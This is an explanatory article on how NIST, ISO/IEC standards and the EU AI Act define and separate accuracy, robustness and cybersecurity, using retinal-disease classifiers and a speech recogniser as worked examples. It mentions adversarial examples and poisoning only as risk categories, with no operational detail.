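# Accuracy and robustness as separate risks in AI risk frameworks: definitions and measurement

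## What accuracy, robustness and risk mean for an AI system

Accuracy is how close an AI system's outputs come to the true or accepted values. Robustness is the system's ability to maintain its level of performance when circumstances change. Frameworks for managing AI risk, which come from standards bodies, legislators and researchers, cover both. A system may do well on the cases its developers tested but badly on those that arise a year later. Assessing risk also requires working out what harm follows from a wrong output, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be.

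A medical image classifier, a program that sorts medical images into categories, can illustrate most of the terms. Google's automated retinal disease assessment (ARDA) grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Clinics in Thailand and India have used it on patients.

### From training data to the clinic

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that ARDA's developers started with more than 130,000 retinal photographs. In training, the program repeatedly receives an image with a known severity grade, predicts a grade, and adjusts its internal parameters slightly so that later predictions are closer to the known grades.

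The known grades are the ground truth, the answers treated as correct when measuring accuracy. Here they come from people, who often disagree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade the same photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. Each specialist working alone had caught only 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease, while a majority vote of the three caught 88%. The choice of reference also changed the classifier's measured performance. Sharper input images clearly improved its detection of mild or worse disease when the researchers scored it against the consensus, but barely improved it when they scored it against a majority vote.

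Developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them as a test set. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines testing data as data used to evaluate a system independently before it goes on the market. Independence matters because a classifier can score well on its training images by memorising them. But even an independent score depends on which patients' eyes are in the test set. At the same setting, an early version of ARDA caught 90.3% of the cases that needed referral in a US test set and 87.0% in a French one.

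Some notation makes this dependence explicit. Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its ground-truth label, and P the distribution of cases, meaning which kinds of patient, camera and disease turn up and how often. Then

Acc(P) = Pr[f(x) = y], for a case (x, y) drawn at random from P.

This is statistical accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, and it is one metric among several. Evaluators can't observe Acc(P) directly, so they estimate it from the share of correct answers on a finite test set. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, ran a deep learning system live in a Thai screening programme with 7,651 patients and measured an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening retinopathy. That figure estimates Acc(P) for the patients, cameras and diagnostic question in that study.

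Developers also decide which inputs the system should handle, known as its intended domain. ARDA's domain covers photographs clear enough to grade, and the software rejects the rest. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes eight months of visits to 11 Thai clinics, where lighting varied and blurred or dark images could come back as "ungradable". In the Indian sample that Brant and colleagues examined, ARDA rejected 20.9% of photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1%. ARDA's developers had chosen a strict threshold to protect the accuracy of the grading that followed. Rejecting hard images raises Acc(P) by shrinking P, so an accuracy figure means little unless it is reported with the limits of the domain.

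### When the cases change

Robustness concerns how Acc(P) changes when P changes to another distribution, P′. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines it similarly, as a measurement of the difference between a system's correctness with and without perturbations.

P often changes without anyone intending it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use, and a new camera is enough to cause one. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained classifiers on retinal images from a Canon camera and tested them on images from a Nikon. The classifiers used a pretrained retinal model other than ARDA. The scores measure how well a classifier ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The score for diabetic retinopathy was similar on Canon images (0.940) and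 Nikon images (0.946), but the score for retinal haemorrhage fell from 0.804 to 0.569, which is close to chance. The haemorrhage scores have wide margins of error, and more of the Nikon images were of poor quality (18.6% against 8.8%), so Tang could not isolate the effect of the camera.

A tester can also apply a perturbation, which is a specified change to an input, such as added noise or altered brightness, and compare the model's results on the original and altered images. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports a test of this kind on RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images. The researchers standardised the colour, contrast and brightness of the background but left the blood vessels and optic disc unchanged. Accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.682.

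An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a system err. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built a retinopathy classifier modelled on Google's published one. It classified 91.0% of unaltered images correctly. They then used the classifier's own parameters to calculate, for each image, which tiny pixel changes would push it towards the wrong answer. The altered images looked the same to a human eye, but accuracy fell to 0%, while the classifier's average confidence in its answers rose from 90.4% to 100%. Pasting a patch of another retinal photograph onto the image altered it far more visibly but left accuracy at 78.5%, so the damage came from how the changes were chosen, not from their size. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous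 in biomedical images*, found that ordinary classifiers of small medical images still kept at most 0.04% accuracy under attack, though classifiers trained on such attacks kept 57% to 74%.

The word "robust" is therefore imprecise on its own. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between something that should stay stable, something that changes, the range of changes considered, and a tolerance for how much the first may move. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, ask "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". In the notation above, a system is robust over a set of distributions, for a given tolerance, if Acc(P′) stays within that tolerance of Acc(P) for every P′ in the set.

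Oddly, this definition compares a model only with its own original performance. A classifier that tosses a coin between "diseased" and "healthy" is right half the time on any P, so its accuracy doesn't fall when P changes and it counts as robust. Freiesleben and Grote point out that robustness is only worth analysing once a model does reasonably well under the original conditions.

### Correct answers and stable answers

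Acc(P) is an average, so it can stay the same while individual predictions change. Suppose that darkening photographs of a hundred patients turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but twenty patients have a different diagnosis. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat a model's overall performance and its individual predictions as separate things that can be robust.

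For an individual output, stability means that the system gives the same output when the input undergoes a specified perturbation, whether or not that output is correct. Take a patient who has retinopathy, and let the perturbation be a slightly darker photograph:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The classifier finds the disease in both versions. | The classifier finds the disease in the original and misses it in the darker version. The patient was lucky with the lighting. |
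| **Wrong** | The classifier misses the disease in both versions. | The classifier misses the disease in the original and finds it in the darker version. A second photograph might expose the error. |

Repeating a test is least likely to catch an answer that is consistently wrong, because the repeat gives the same answer. Dust on a lens could cause such an error. Krause and colleagues found that human graders often disagreed over image artefacts that resembled microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that mark early disease. They also found that the same dust spot or lens flaw would recur across many images. A classifier that mistook the spot for a microaneurysm would repeat the mistake on every retake.

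The lucky answer causes a different problem because it counts as a full success in Acc(P), and the score doesn't distinguish it from other correct answers. Luck can also be systematic. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, uses the example of a model that has learned to use grass as a shortcut for predicting "cow". It may be right for every cow in a meadow, even if the picture is slightly blurred, but fail for a cow on a beach. The column an answer is placed in therefore depends on which perturbations the tester tried.

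Nor is stability always welcome. In the RETFound experiment, the researchers also painted over the lesions that their software had detected, and accuracy hardly changed, from 0.806 to 0.803. Lesions are visible signs of disease, so a classifier that keeps its answer when they disappear may be relying on something else. (It may not. The software could have missed some lesions, and traces of the others could have survived the painting.)

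### From an error rate to a risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An error rate measures neither, because the harm from errors also depends on how often the conditions that cause them arise, whether anybody catches them, and what happens if nobody does. A spam filter that misfiled one message in twenty, for example, would do little damage, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, guidance from the German network regulator, places spam filters among the applications that present no particular risk.

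ARDA's record in India shows that an AI system can make errors without causing harm. Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 patients after the system had screened about 600,000. It had wrongly graded four patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages, as moderate. But the clinics referred everyone with moderate disease or worse, so all four patients were referred, and the rate of missed referrals for severe disease was zero.

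The same data show that statistical accuracy can be a poor measure of harm. Only 3.7% of the patients with gradable photographs had disease that advanced, so a program that answered "not severe" for every patient would be 96.3% accurate while missing everyone in danger of going blind. ARDA's accuracy was almost the same, at about 96.4%, although it caught 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the others.

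False alarms also do harm, though it is milder. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), one classifier missed only 1 of 167 diseased eyes in an outside dataset but raised 156 false alarms, for an accuracy of roughly 57% over 366 images. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Sometimes patients are harmed without any wrong diagnosis. In the Thai clinics, patients with ungradable images were at first referred automatically, and Beede mentions the unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety that followed. The researchers changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed those images first.

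Robustness affects risk in the same indirect way. A test under P′ measures how badly the system performs if P′ occurs, but someone still has to judge how likely P′ is. A purchasing plan may show whether a camera will be replaced. The likelihood of adversarial examples depends on motive, which is why Finlayson and colleagues spent much of their paper on the economics of medical fraud, including the case of an insurer that alters mildly positive images to avoid paying for surgery. Safeguards also affect risk. In the Thai screening study, retina specialists re-read every image, which lowered the probability of harm without changing Acc(P).

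### Three kinds of document

Some frameworks list the characteristics a good system should have. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names seven groups of characteristics, including safety, fairness, and security and resilience. It discusses accuracy and robustness together under the heading "valid and reliable". NIST notes that some kinds of failure cause greater harm than others, but it leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. A revised version is in progress.

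The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes obligations that take effect in stages and increase with the level of risk. Providers of high-risk systems must show, before selling them, that the systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act mostly doesn't define what counts as appropriate, and Tamponi and colleagues criticise it for giving no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds and leaving the detail to technical standards.

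Risk catalogues sort things that can go wrong into categories. Their entries are failures or harms, whereas NIST lists qualities and the Act sets duties. Suppose a hospital replaces its Canon camera with a Nikon and its classifier begins to miss haemorrhages. Under NIST's list, the system lacks robustness. Under the Act, if the system is high-risk, the question is whether its provider met a legal obligation. The compiler of a risk catalogue has to decide whether to classify the event under wrong outputs, changed conditions or injured patients.

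## How NIST and ISO define accuracy and robustness

NIST defined accuracy and robustness three times between October 2021 and January 2023. It kept both terms but changed what they covered, and the final version replaced NIST's own wording with definitions from an international vocabulary. The drafts are still online, so "NIST's definition" is ambiguous unless the version is given.

### Two drafts and a framework

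NIST's discussion draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) lists four technical characteristics of a trustworthy system: accuracy, reliability, robustness, and "resilience or security". NIST explained the first three by analogy with kinds of validity in statistics and social science. It compared accuracy to statistical conclusion validity and robustness to external validity, which is whether a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. NIST thought developers could measure all four characteristics with largely automatic procedures, and in principle with the same measures in every field.

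NIST published the initial draft of the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), five months later. It has the same four headings, but some of the content has moved.

| | October 2021 | March 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | The model correctly captures a relationship in its training data. | Same as 2021. | Results are close to true or accepted values. |
| **Reliability** | Small input changes don't affect the output, and there is no measurement bias. | The model consistently gives the same results, within statistical error. | The system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. |
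| **Robustness** | The model works in settings beyond its training. | The model has little sensitivity to uncontrollable factors and keeps working when components are faulty. | The system maintains its performance under a variety of circumstances. |
| **Resilience** | The model withstands attacks and unexpected changes. | Same as 2021. | The system withstands unexpected events or changes, or degrades safely. |

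Suppose a slightly darker photograph makes a retinal classifier miss a patient's disease. This is a failure of reliability under the 2021 draft, because a small change in the input altered the output, but a failure of robustness under the 2022 draft. If a new camera lowers the classifier's accuracy, that is a robustness problem under both drafts, since both suggest measuring robustness by the errors a model makes on new datasets.

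Some readers of the 2022 draft, including the Responsible AI Institute (RAII), doubted that its categories could be kept separate in testing. RAII was trying out its own assessment scheme at the time and told NIST that it was "often difficult to even make decisions between what is being tested". RAII was referring to the line between technical and "socio-technical" characteristics such as explainability. It worried that separate categories would hide how much the characteristics depend on one another and suggest that evaluators could test each category alone. The same worry applies to accuracy and robustness, although RAII's own scheme also separated them, with model accuracy under "system operations" and data drift and reliability under "robustness, security, and safety".

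The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), no longer gives accuracy and robustness their own headings and instead places both under "valid and reliable". NIST treats this characteristic as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and draws it as the base for most of the others. The framework moves resilience to a different heading, "secure and resilient".

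### The definitions NIST borrowed

The 2023 definitions come from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The British standards body, BSI, lists it as published on 22 July 2022 and current but under review (*ISO/IEC TS 5723*, 2022). The vocabulary lists accuracy, reliability, resilience and robustness as separate characteristics (ISO/IEC, 2022). According to its introduction, ISO and IEC wrote it for information technology in general rather than for AI, and took most of its definitions from their existing vocabularies.

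Accuracy is the "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", or to values accepted as true. Accepted values include ground truth that depends on human judgement, such as the retina specialists' consensus grades. Closeness suits a measured quantity better than a diagnosis, because an estimate of blood pressure can be close to the true value, but "no disease" is either right or wrong. NIST covers such cases by naming false positive and false negative rates as measures of accuracy. It also wants evaluators to consider how people and the system perform together, and to report the test method along with the result.

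Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST explains it as correct operation under the conditions of expected use, possibly over the system's whole lifetime. (The framework attributes this definition to "the same standard" as its definition of validation, which is ISO 9000. The citation that follows is to TS 5723, and that is the one to use.)

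NIST and ISO define robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This definition includes only one of the four things that Freiesleben and Grote require in a robustness claim, the performance that should stay stable. It doesn't specify the circumstances, their range or how much loss of performance is tolerable.

NIST adds two requirements. In an unexpected setting, a robust system should perform exactly as it does under expected uses, and it should minimise potential harm to people. Read literally, the first requirement allows no loss of performance. A system can fail the first requirement and still do well on the second. For example, a classifier that refuses every photograph from an unfamiliar camera has lost all its performance on those photographs, but it may still minimise harm if a specialist then reads them promptly.

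### One test for both properties

NIST says measures of accuracy should "demonstrate external validity (generalizable beyond the training conditions)", which resembles robustness. A paragraph later, it introduces the other property as "robustness or generalizability". In the 2021 draft, robustness meant external validity. By 2023, NIST also expected measures of accuracy to demonstrate it.

The same test can therefore measure both accuracy and robustness. For example, a developer might train a classifier on photographs from a Canon camera and sell it to a hospital that uses a Nikon. Testing the classifier on Nikon photographs measures accuracy in the way NIST recommends, on data that represent expected use and lie beyond the training conditions. It also tests robustness, because the camera has changed.

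Let P be the distribution of Canon cases and P′ the distribution of Nikon cases. The test's evidence about accuracy in the hospital is Acc(P′). Its evidence about robustness is the performance drop, Acc(P) − Acc(P′), which also requires a result on Canon photographs. Without that result, if the classifier is right on 80% of the Nikon photographs, its accuracy could have fallen from 95% or been 80% all along.

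NIST's wording offers one way to separate the two properties, because it ties accuracy to "conditions of expected use" and extends robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated. The boundary therefore depends on what users plan to do. If the hospital plans to keep using a Canon camera, a test on photographs from a Nikon is evidence only about robustness. If the hospital then orders a Nikon, the same result is also evidence about accuracy under expected use, even though the classifier and the photographs have not changed.

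NIST also remarks that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, but it gives no example.

### Robustness in the MEASURE function

The second half of the framework describes what organisations should do about these characteristics, under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides each function into categories and then into subcategories, each describing an outcome to achieve. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook text for the third function, mentions robustness in several places but has no separate subcategory for it.

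NIST first addresses robustness under MEASURE 2.5, which requires an organisation to demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits of its generalisability beyond the conditions of development. The suggested actions include establishing or identifying measures of robustness and reliability and documenting them. Another action covers external validity. NIST doesn't specify a robustness measure or a passing score. It also suggests testing the system in scenarios that differ from its operational environment, and logging any attempt to use it outside its range of validity.

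MEASURE 2.6 covers safety, and its metrics include robustness along with reliability, real-time monitoring and the speed of response to failures. The actions include stress tests under likely scenarios, such as heavy load, and under conditions beyond the system's known limits. An organisation should record the conditions under which it has shown that the system fails safely, so a system that stops working can still do well on this subcategory.

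Deliberate attacks fall under MEASURE 2.7, which covers security and resilience. NIST counts adversarial examples as a security concern and says only that resilience "relates to robustness". Yet one action under 2.7 is to change security procedures to increase "robustness and resilience to attacks". An organisation that attacks its own classifier with altered images could reasonably report the result under 2.7, under the robustness measures of 2.5, or under both.

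Accuracy has no subcategory either. The most direct instructions for measuring it are under MEASURE 2.3, where organisations measure performance in conditions similar to deployment, and MEASURE 2.4, where they monitor the system in production. But MEASURE 2.3 also covers robustness, since NIST suggests documenting how much "distributional shift or model drift from baseline performance is acceptable".

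An organisation that works through the subcategories one by one could therefore complete its file with no section on robustness. The new camera might appear as a limitation under 2.5 and as drift under 2.4, while the attacks appear under 2.7. The structure doesn't require anyone to report these results together. Because the framework is voluntary, this gives organisations freedom, but it also makes it possible to overlook something.

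On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the revision of version 1.0 that it had said was in progress. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the US administration is trying to establish in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026). The draft is compatible with version 1.0, keeps the same four functions and 72 subcategories, and gives more attention to generative AI and agents. It is open for comment until 8 February 2027. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

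NIST's revision could keep the framework's structure and still change its definitions. Between 2021 and 2022, NIST kept all four technical headings but gave two of them new meanings. Until NIST finishes the revision, version 1.0 is the final text to cite, with its number and date.

### Two branches in ISO/IEC 25059

ISO and IEC's own standard on the quality of AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, separates accuracy and robustness more firmly. It is a quality model, which divides quality into characteristics and then into sub-characteristics. It covers functional correctness and robustness in separate clauses (ISO/IEC, 2023).

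Functional correctness is how well a system's outputs meet the needs of its task. It is part of functional suitability, which concerns whether a product does what its users need. The term comes from ISO/IEC 25010, the general model for software, but the drafters had to modify its definition for AI. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software architecture site, quotes their explanation that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A payroll program that miscalculates a salary has a bug, but a classifier that misses one diseased eye in thirty may be working as well as its developers expected.

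Robustness is on another branch, as a sub-characteristic of reliability. This fits a little awkwardly with TS 5723, where reliability concerns performance under given conditions and robustness concerns performance when conditions vary. The two schemes are consistent if the "given conditions" already include the variations. For example, a system specified for both dim and bright rooms is unreliable if it fails in a dim one. NIST instead puts accuracy, reliability and robustness under one heading.

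Because functional correctness and robustness are separate branches of the tree, an assessor has to fill in an entry for each, and a good functional correctness score can't replace a missing robustness score. But the tree doesn't specify which entry a particular test belongs under, and the test on Nikon photographs could go under either.

ISO/IEC are also revising this model. They list the second edition, which will replace the 2023 edition, as a Draft International Standard in its enquiry phase, when national standards bodies vote and comment. The Serbian standards body's entry for the draft, *naSRPS EN ISO/IEC 25059* (ISS, 2025), dates this phase from 18 December 2025 to 19 February 2026.

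### Sorting tests by their purpose

A third ISO/IEC document, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI. ISO/IEC (2025) issued it as a Draft International Standard dated 8 December 2025, with a warning that the text may change and may not yet be called an International Standard.

The document defines performance as a quantitative measure of what ISO/IEC 25059 calls functional correctness. Performance is measured under typical conditions, while robustness concerns how well it holds up under alternate, extreme or unwanted ones. The document defines robustness as maintaining performance under "any" circumstances, which is stricter than the "variety" of circumstances in TS 5723 and which no real system could satisfy. In practice, it has the organisation specify which circumstances are meant.

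They admit that the two kinds of test can look alike, since both compare one performance figure with another, but "the objective pursued by the assessment is not the same". For example, a developer may compare performance on inputs with and without some feature. This is analysing performance if the aim is to understand the model and improve its design, but assessing robustness if the aim is to learn how the system responds to an undesirable feature or condition.

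The drafters use the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and a corrupted audio file all test in-domain robustness, because they occur within the recogniser's intended domain. So do technical terms borrowed from English, which are part of German but unusual in it. Austrian German lies outside the domain, so testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers measures what the drafters call out-of-distribution robustness. Such a test doesn't mean that anyone designed the recogniser for Austrian speakers, but the result can inform users who might try it in Austria.

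The same error rate can be part of a performance analysis or a robustness assessment, depending on why it is calculated. A representative test of German already contains some of the borrowed words, and an engineer can calculate a separate error rate for them. This is performance analysis if the engineer wants to decide what training data to add, and a robustness assessment if the aim is to find out whether the recogniser copes with atypical words.

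In another example, the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the speakers in one setting are men. Overall performance may then differ from the figure measured on the balanced mix, which the drafters call a robustness concern. If the recogniser's accuracy is m for men and w for women, and everyone speaks for the same length of time, overall accuracy is 0.5m + 0.5w in the intended domain and 0.8m + 0.2w in the new setting, a change of 0.3(m − w).

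In an invented example, a speech recogniser is 96% accurate for men and 90% accurate for women. Its overall accuracy is 93% when half the speakers are men, 94.8% when 80% are men, and 91.2% when 80% are women. The recogniser processes each voice the same way in all three cases, so the average changes only because the mix of speakers does.

Discovering this doesn't require a new test, because the accuracy figures for men and women are enough to calculate overall accuracy for any mix. Overall accuracy can't fall below 90%, so the largest possible drop from the balanced mix is three percentage points, half the gap between the groups. The calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, so it would fail if the men in the new setting also had unfamiliar accents. NIST treats results for separate segments of the data as part of measuring accuracy. In the ISO/IEC draft, the same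 breakdown could be an analysis of performance or the whole basis of a robustness assessment.

### Whether an auditor can check a purpose

The ISO/IEC draft requires several documents that an auditor can check in place of the developer's intentions, which can't be inspected. Before a robustness assessment, the organisation must define the intended domain, say whether it is testing inside or outside that domain, and identify the atypical conditions or alternate domains it is considering. For most of the methods in the draft, it must also set a threshold in advance, such as the largest performance drop it will accept, and the system counts as robust only if the result stays within that threshold. An analysis of performance needs no such threshold. An auditor can therefore look for a dated plan that states one.

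Without the plan, the distinction is easy to abuse. Suppose a developer tests the recogniser on five dialects and finds a large drop on two. It could report the other three as robustness assessments and label the two bad results internal analysis, meant to improve the next version. The developer might even believe both labels. An auditor with only the test results can't show that the developer chose the labels after testing, but an auditor with a plan listing all five dialects can ask why two weren't reported.

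The draft allows some adjustment even when there is a plan. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start can set one during development, based partly on an evaluation of baseline performance. This may be sensible, since few people know at the start how well a model will perform, but it also lets a developer choose the threshold after seeing some of the scores. The organisation may also refine its definition of the domain during development. If the domain first included Austrian German and the recogniser does badly on it, the developer can narrow the domain to German as spoken in Germany. The poor result then falls outside the conditions the system was designed for. To detect this, an auditor would need both the earlier and final definitions, and the date of the Austrian test.

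## How EU law separates accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

NIST's framework and the ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes accuracy and robustness legal duties for providers of high-risk systems and adds cybersecurity as a third. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A retinal classifier sold as a medical device would normally belong to the first group.

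The duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are all in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 of the AI Act has five numbered paragraphs, but some papers number them differently. Tamponi and colleagues, for example, cite 15.3 for resilience to errors and 15.4 for feedback loops, though both rules are in paragraph 4 of the official text.

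Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity all reach an appropriate level and remain consistent throughout its lifecycle. The AI Act's explanatory preamble (Recital 74) links the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent" performance. They suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency. By that measure, a classifier that is always 80% accurate is more consistent than one that varies between 90% and 95%, so whether the level is appropriate must still be judged separately.

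Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to work with metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for the science of measurement, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Recital 74 refers to EU rules on weighing and measuring instruments. An inspector can check a shop's scales against a known weight, but the nearest equivalent for a retinal classifier is a set of grades that specialists have agreed on.

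Paragraph 3, which covers only accuracy, requires providers to declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13, on transparency, separately requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues infer from the plural "metrics" in paragraph 3 that accuracy is an objective that providers can measure in several ways. They also cite Annex IV of the Act, under which providers document accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people a system is meant for.

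Paragraph 4 sets out the robustness duty in three parts. The first requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, and requires providers to take technical and organisational measures. The second gives technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan, as one way to achieve robustness. Redundancy works well if a component breaks but helps less with a distribution shift, because a backup copy of the same classifier will make the same mistakes on photographs from an unfamiliar camera. A specialist who takes over when the software performs poorly would be a more useful backup.

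The third part of paragraph 4 covers systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a retinal classifier is used to decide which patients see a specialist, and is then trained on the specialists' diagnoses. The patients it wrongly cleared never see a specialist, so their cases never enter the new training data and the classifier can't learn from those errors.

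A classifier that stops learning before it goes on sale falls outside that rule. Nolte and colleagues note that its outputs can still shift the distribution of later cases, and the model, which doesn't update, may then perform worse. They think providers may have to address this under paragraph 1 because it affects accuracy.

Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also lists attacks specific to AI that providers must address where appropriate. Data poisoning manipulates the training data, while model poisoning manipulates a pretrained component that the developer builds on. Adversarial examples are manipulated inputs, and confidentiality attacks extract information about the model or its training data. The list ends with "model flaws". Nolte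 and colleagues say this term has no established meaning in machine learning and propose reading it as flaws that let someone exploit one of the other weaknesses.

### What the Commission asked for

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests them, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission checks each standard against the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it.

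The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced one from May 2023. It lists ten areas for standards, with accuracy sixth, robustness seventh and cybersecurity eighth. The Commission calls these three "separate areas" but tells CEN and CENELEC to keep the standards coherent, because Article 15(1) imposes the three duties together.

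The Commission gives very different instructions for the three areas. It defines accuracy, which the Act does not, as the capability of a system to perform the task its developers designed it for. It adds that statistical accuracy has a more limited meaning and is only one possible metric. The standard must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission does not define robustness, and its only specific instruction is that the standard must cover everything in Article 15(4). The cybersecurity instruction refers to Article 15(5) in the same way, and also to the security requirements in a separate EU law on products with digital elements.

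The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, gave a similar warning about statistical accuracy in early 2022, when it argued that the draft Act relied wrongly on accuracy metrics. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, repeats the argument using the example of cancer diagnosis, where a system can have high accuracy and still miss many people who are ill. The Commission's 2023 request already contained almost the same definition of accuracy as the current one. Shrishak called that definition a step in the right direction but thought the word "accuracy" was still misleading.

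The broad definition addresses ICCL's objection, but it also brings accuracy closer to robustness. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is nearly what the Commission means by accuracy, and an intended purpose includes the specific conditions of use. One test can therefore concern both properties, as under NIST's framework. If a provider sells its classifier for use in dimly lit clinics, a failure in dim light is an accuracy problem, but it may also be a robustness problem if dim light counts as an inconsistency in the environment. The definition doesn't determine which standard the test belongs under.

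Separate standards also can't remove the dependence of one measurement on the other. Nolte and colleagues point out that the size of a performance drop depends on the accuracy metric, so a system may look more robust under one metric than under another. In an invented example, a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 40 have severe disease, with two cameras:

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
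| **Severe cases caught** | 38 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| **Others correctly cleared** | 930 of 960 | 940 of 960 |
| **Statistical accuracy** | 96.8% | 96.0% |

Performance drops by 0.8 percentage points when measured by statistical accuracy, but by 45 points when measured by the share of severe cases caught. A provider could pick the first metric and report that the system is robust. Nolte and colleagues compare this to "fairness hacking", or choosing favourable metrics in fairness tests, and want standards to guide the choice of metrics that providers later use to assess robustness.

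Under the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC may base European standards on international ones only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations, so they can't automatically adopt ISO and IEC's definitions to solve these problems. The Commission's definition of accuracy is broader than the one in ISO and IEC's vocabulary of trustworthiness, and closer to the definition of functional correctness in ISO/IEC 25059.

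### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Nolte and colleagues distinguish Article 15(4), on robustness, from Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, by whether the threat to a system's performance is unintentional or deliberate. The term "robustness" covers both in machine learning, so they match research on noise and distribution shift to Article 15(4) and research on adversarial examples to Article 15(5). A drop in performance caused by a hospital's new scanner is a robustness problem under this reading. Jailbreaks, which trick a language model into ignoring its safety rules, fit better under cybersecurity.

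A tester who sees only the wrong output may be unable to tell which paragraph applies. For example, a dark spot on a photograph might make a classifier report disease in a healthy eye. The failure comes under paragraph 4 if the spot is dust on the lens, but paragraph 5 may apply if somebody added it to justify an unnecessary operation. The remedy may be the same in both cases.

The second case is less clear than it looks, because the general duty in paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties", and a clinic that alters its own patients' images to increase its income is an authorised user. The same paragraph's list of AI-specific attacks includes adversarial examples without specifying who makes them, so a court could still apply it to the clinic. But a provider that planned only for outsiders would miss the kind of medical fraud that concerned Finlayson and colleagues.

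The EU initially treated resilience to attack as part of robustness. According to Nolte and colleagues, the 2019 ethics guidelines from an expert group appointed by the Commission included it under "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still placed attacks under "robustness and accuracy". Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The separation is incomplete, because Recital 27 of the final Act still describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance.

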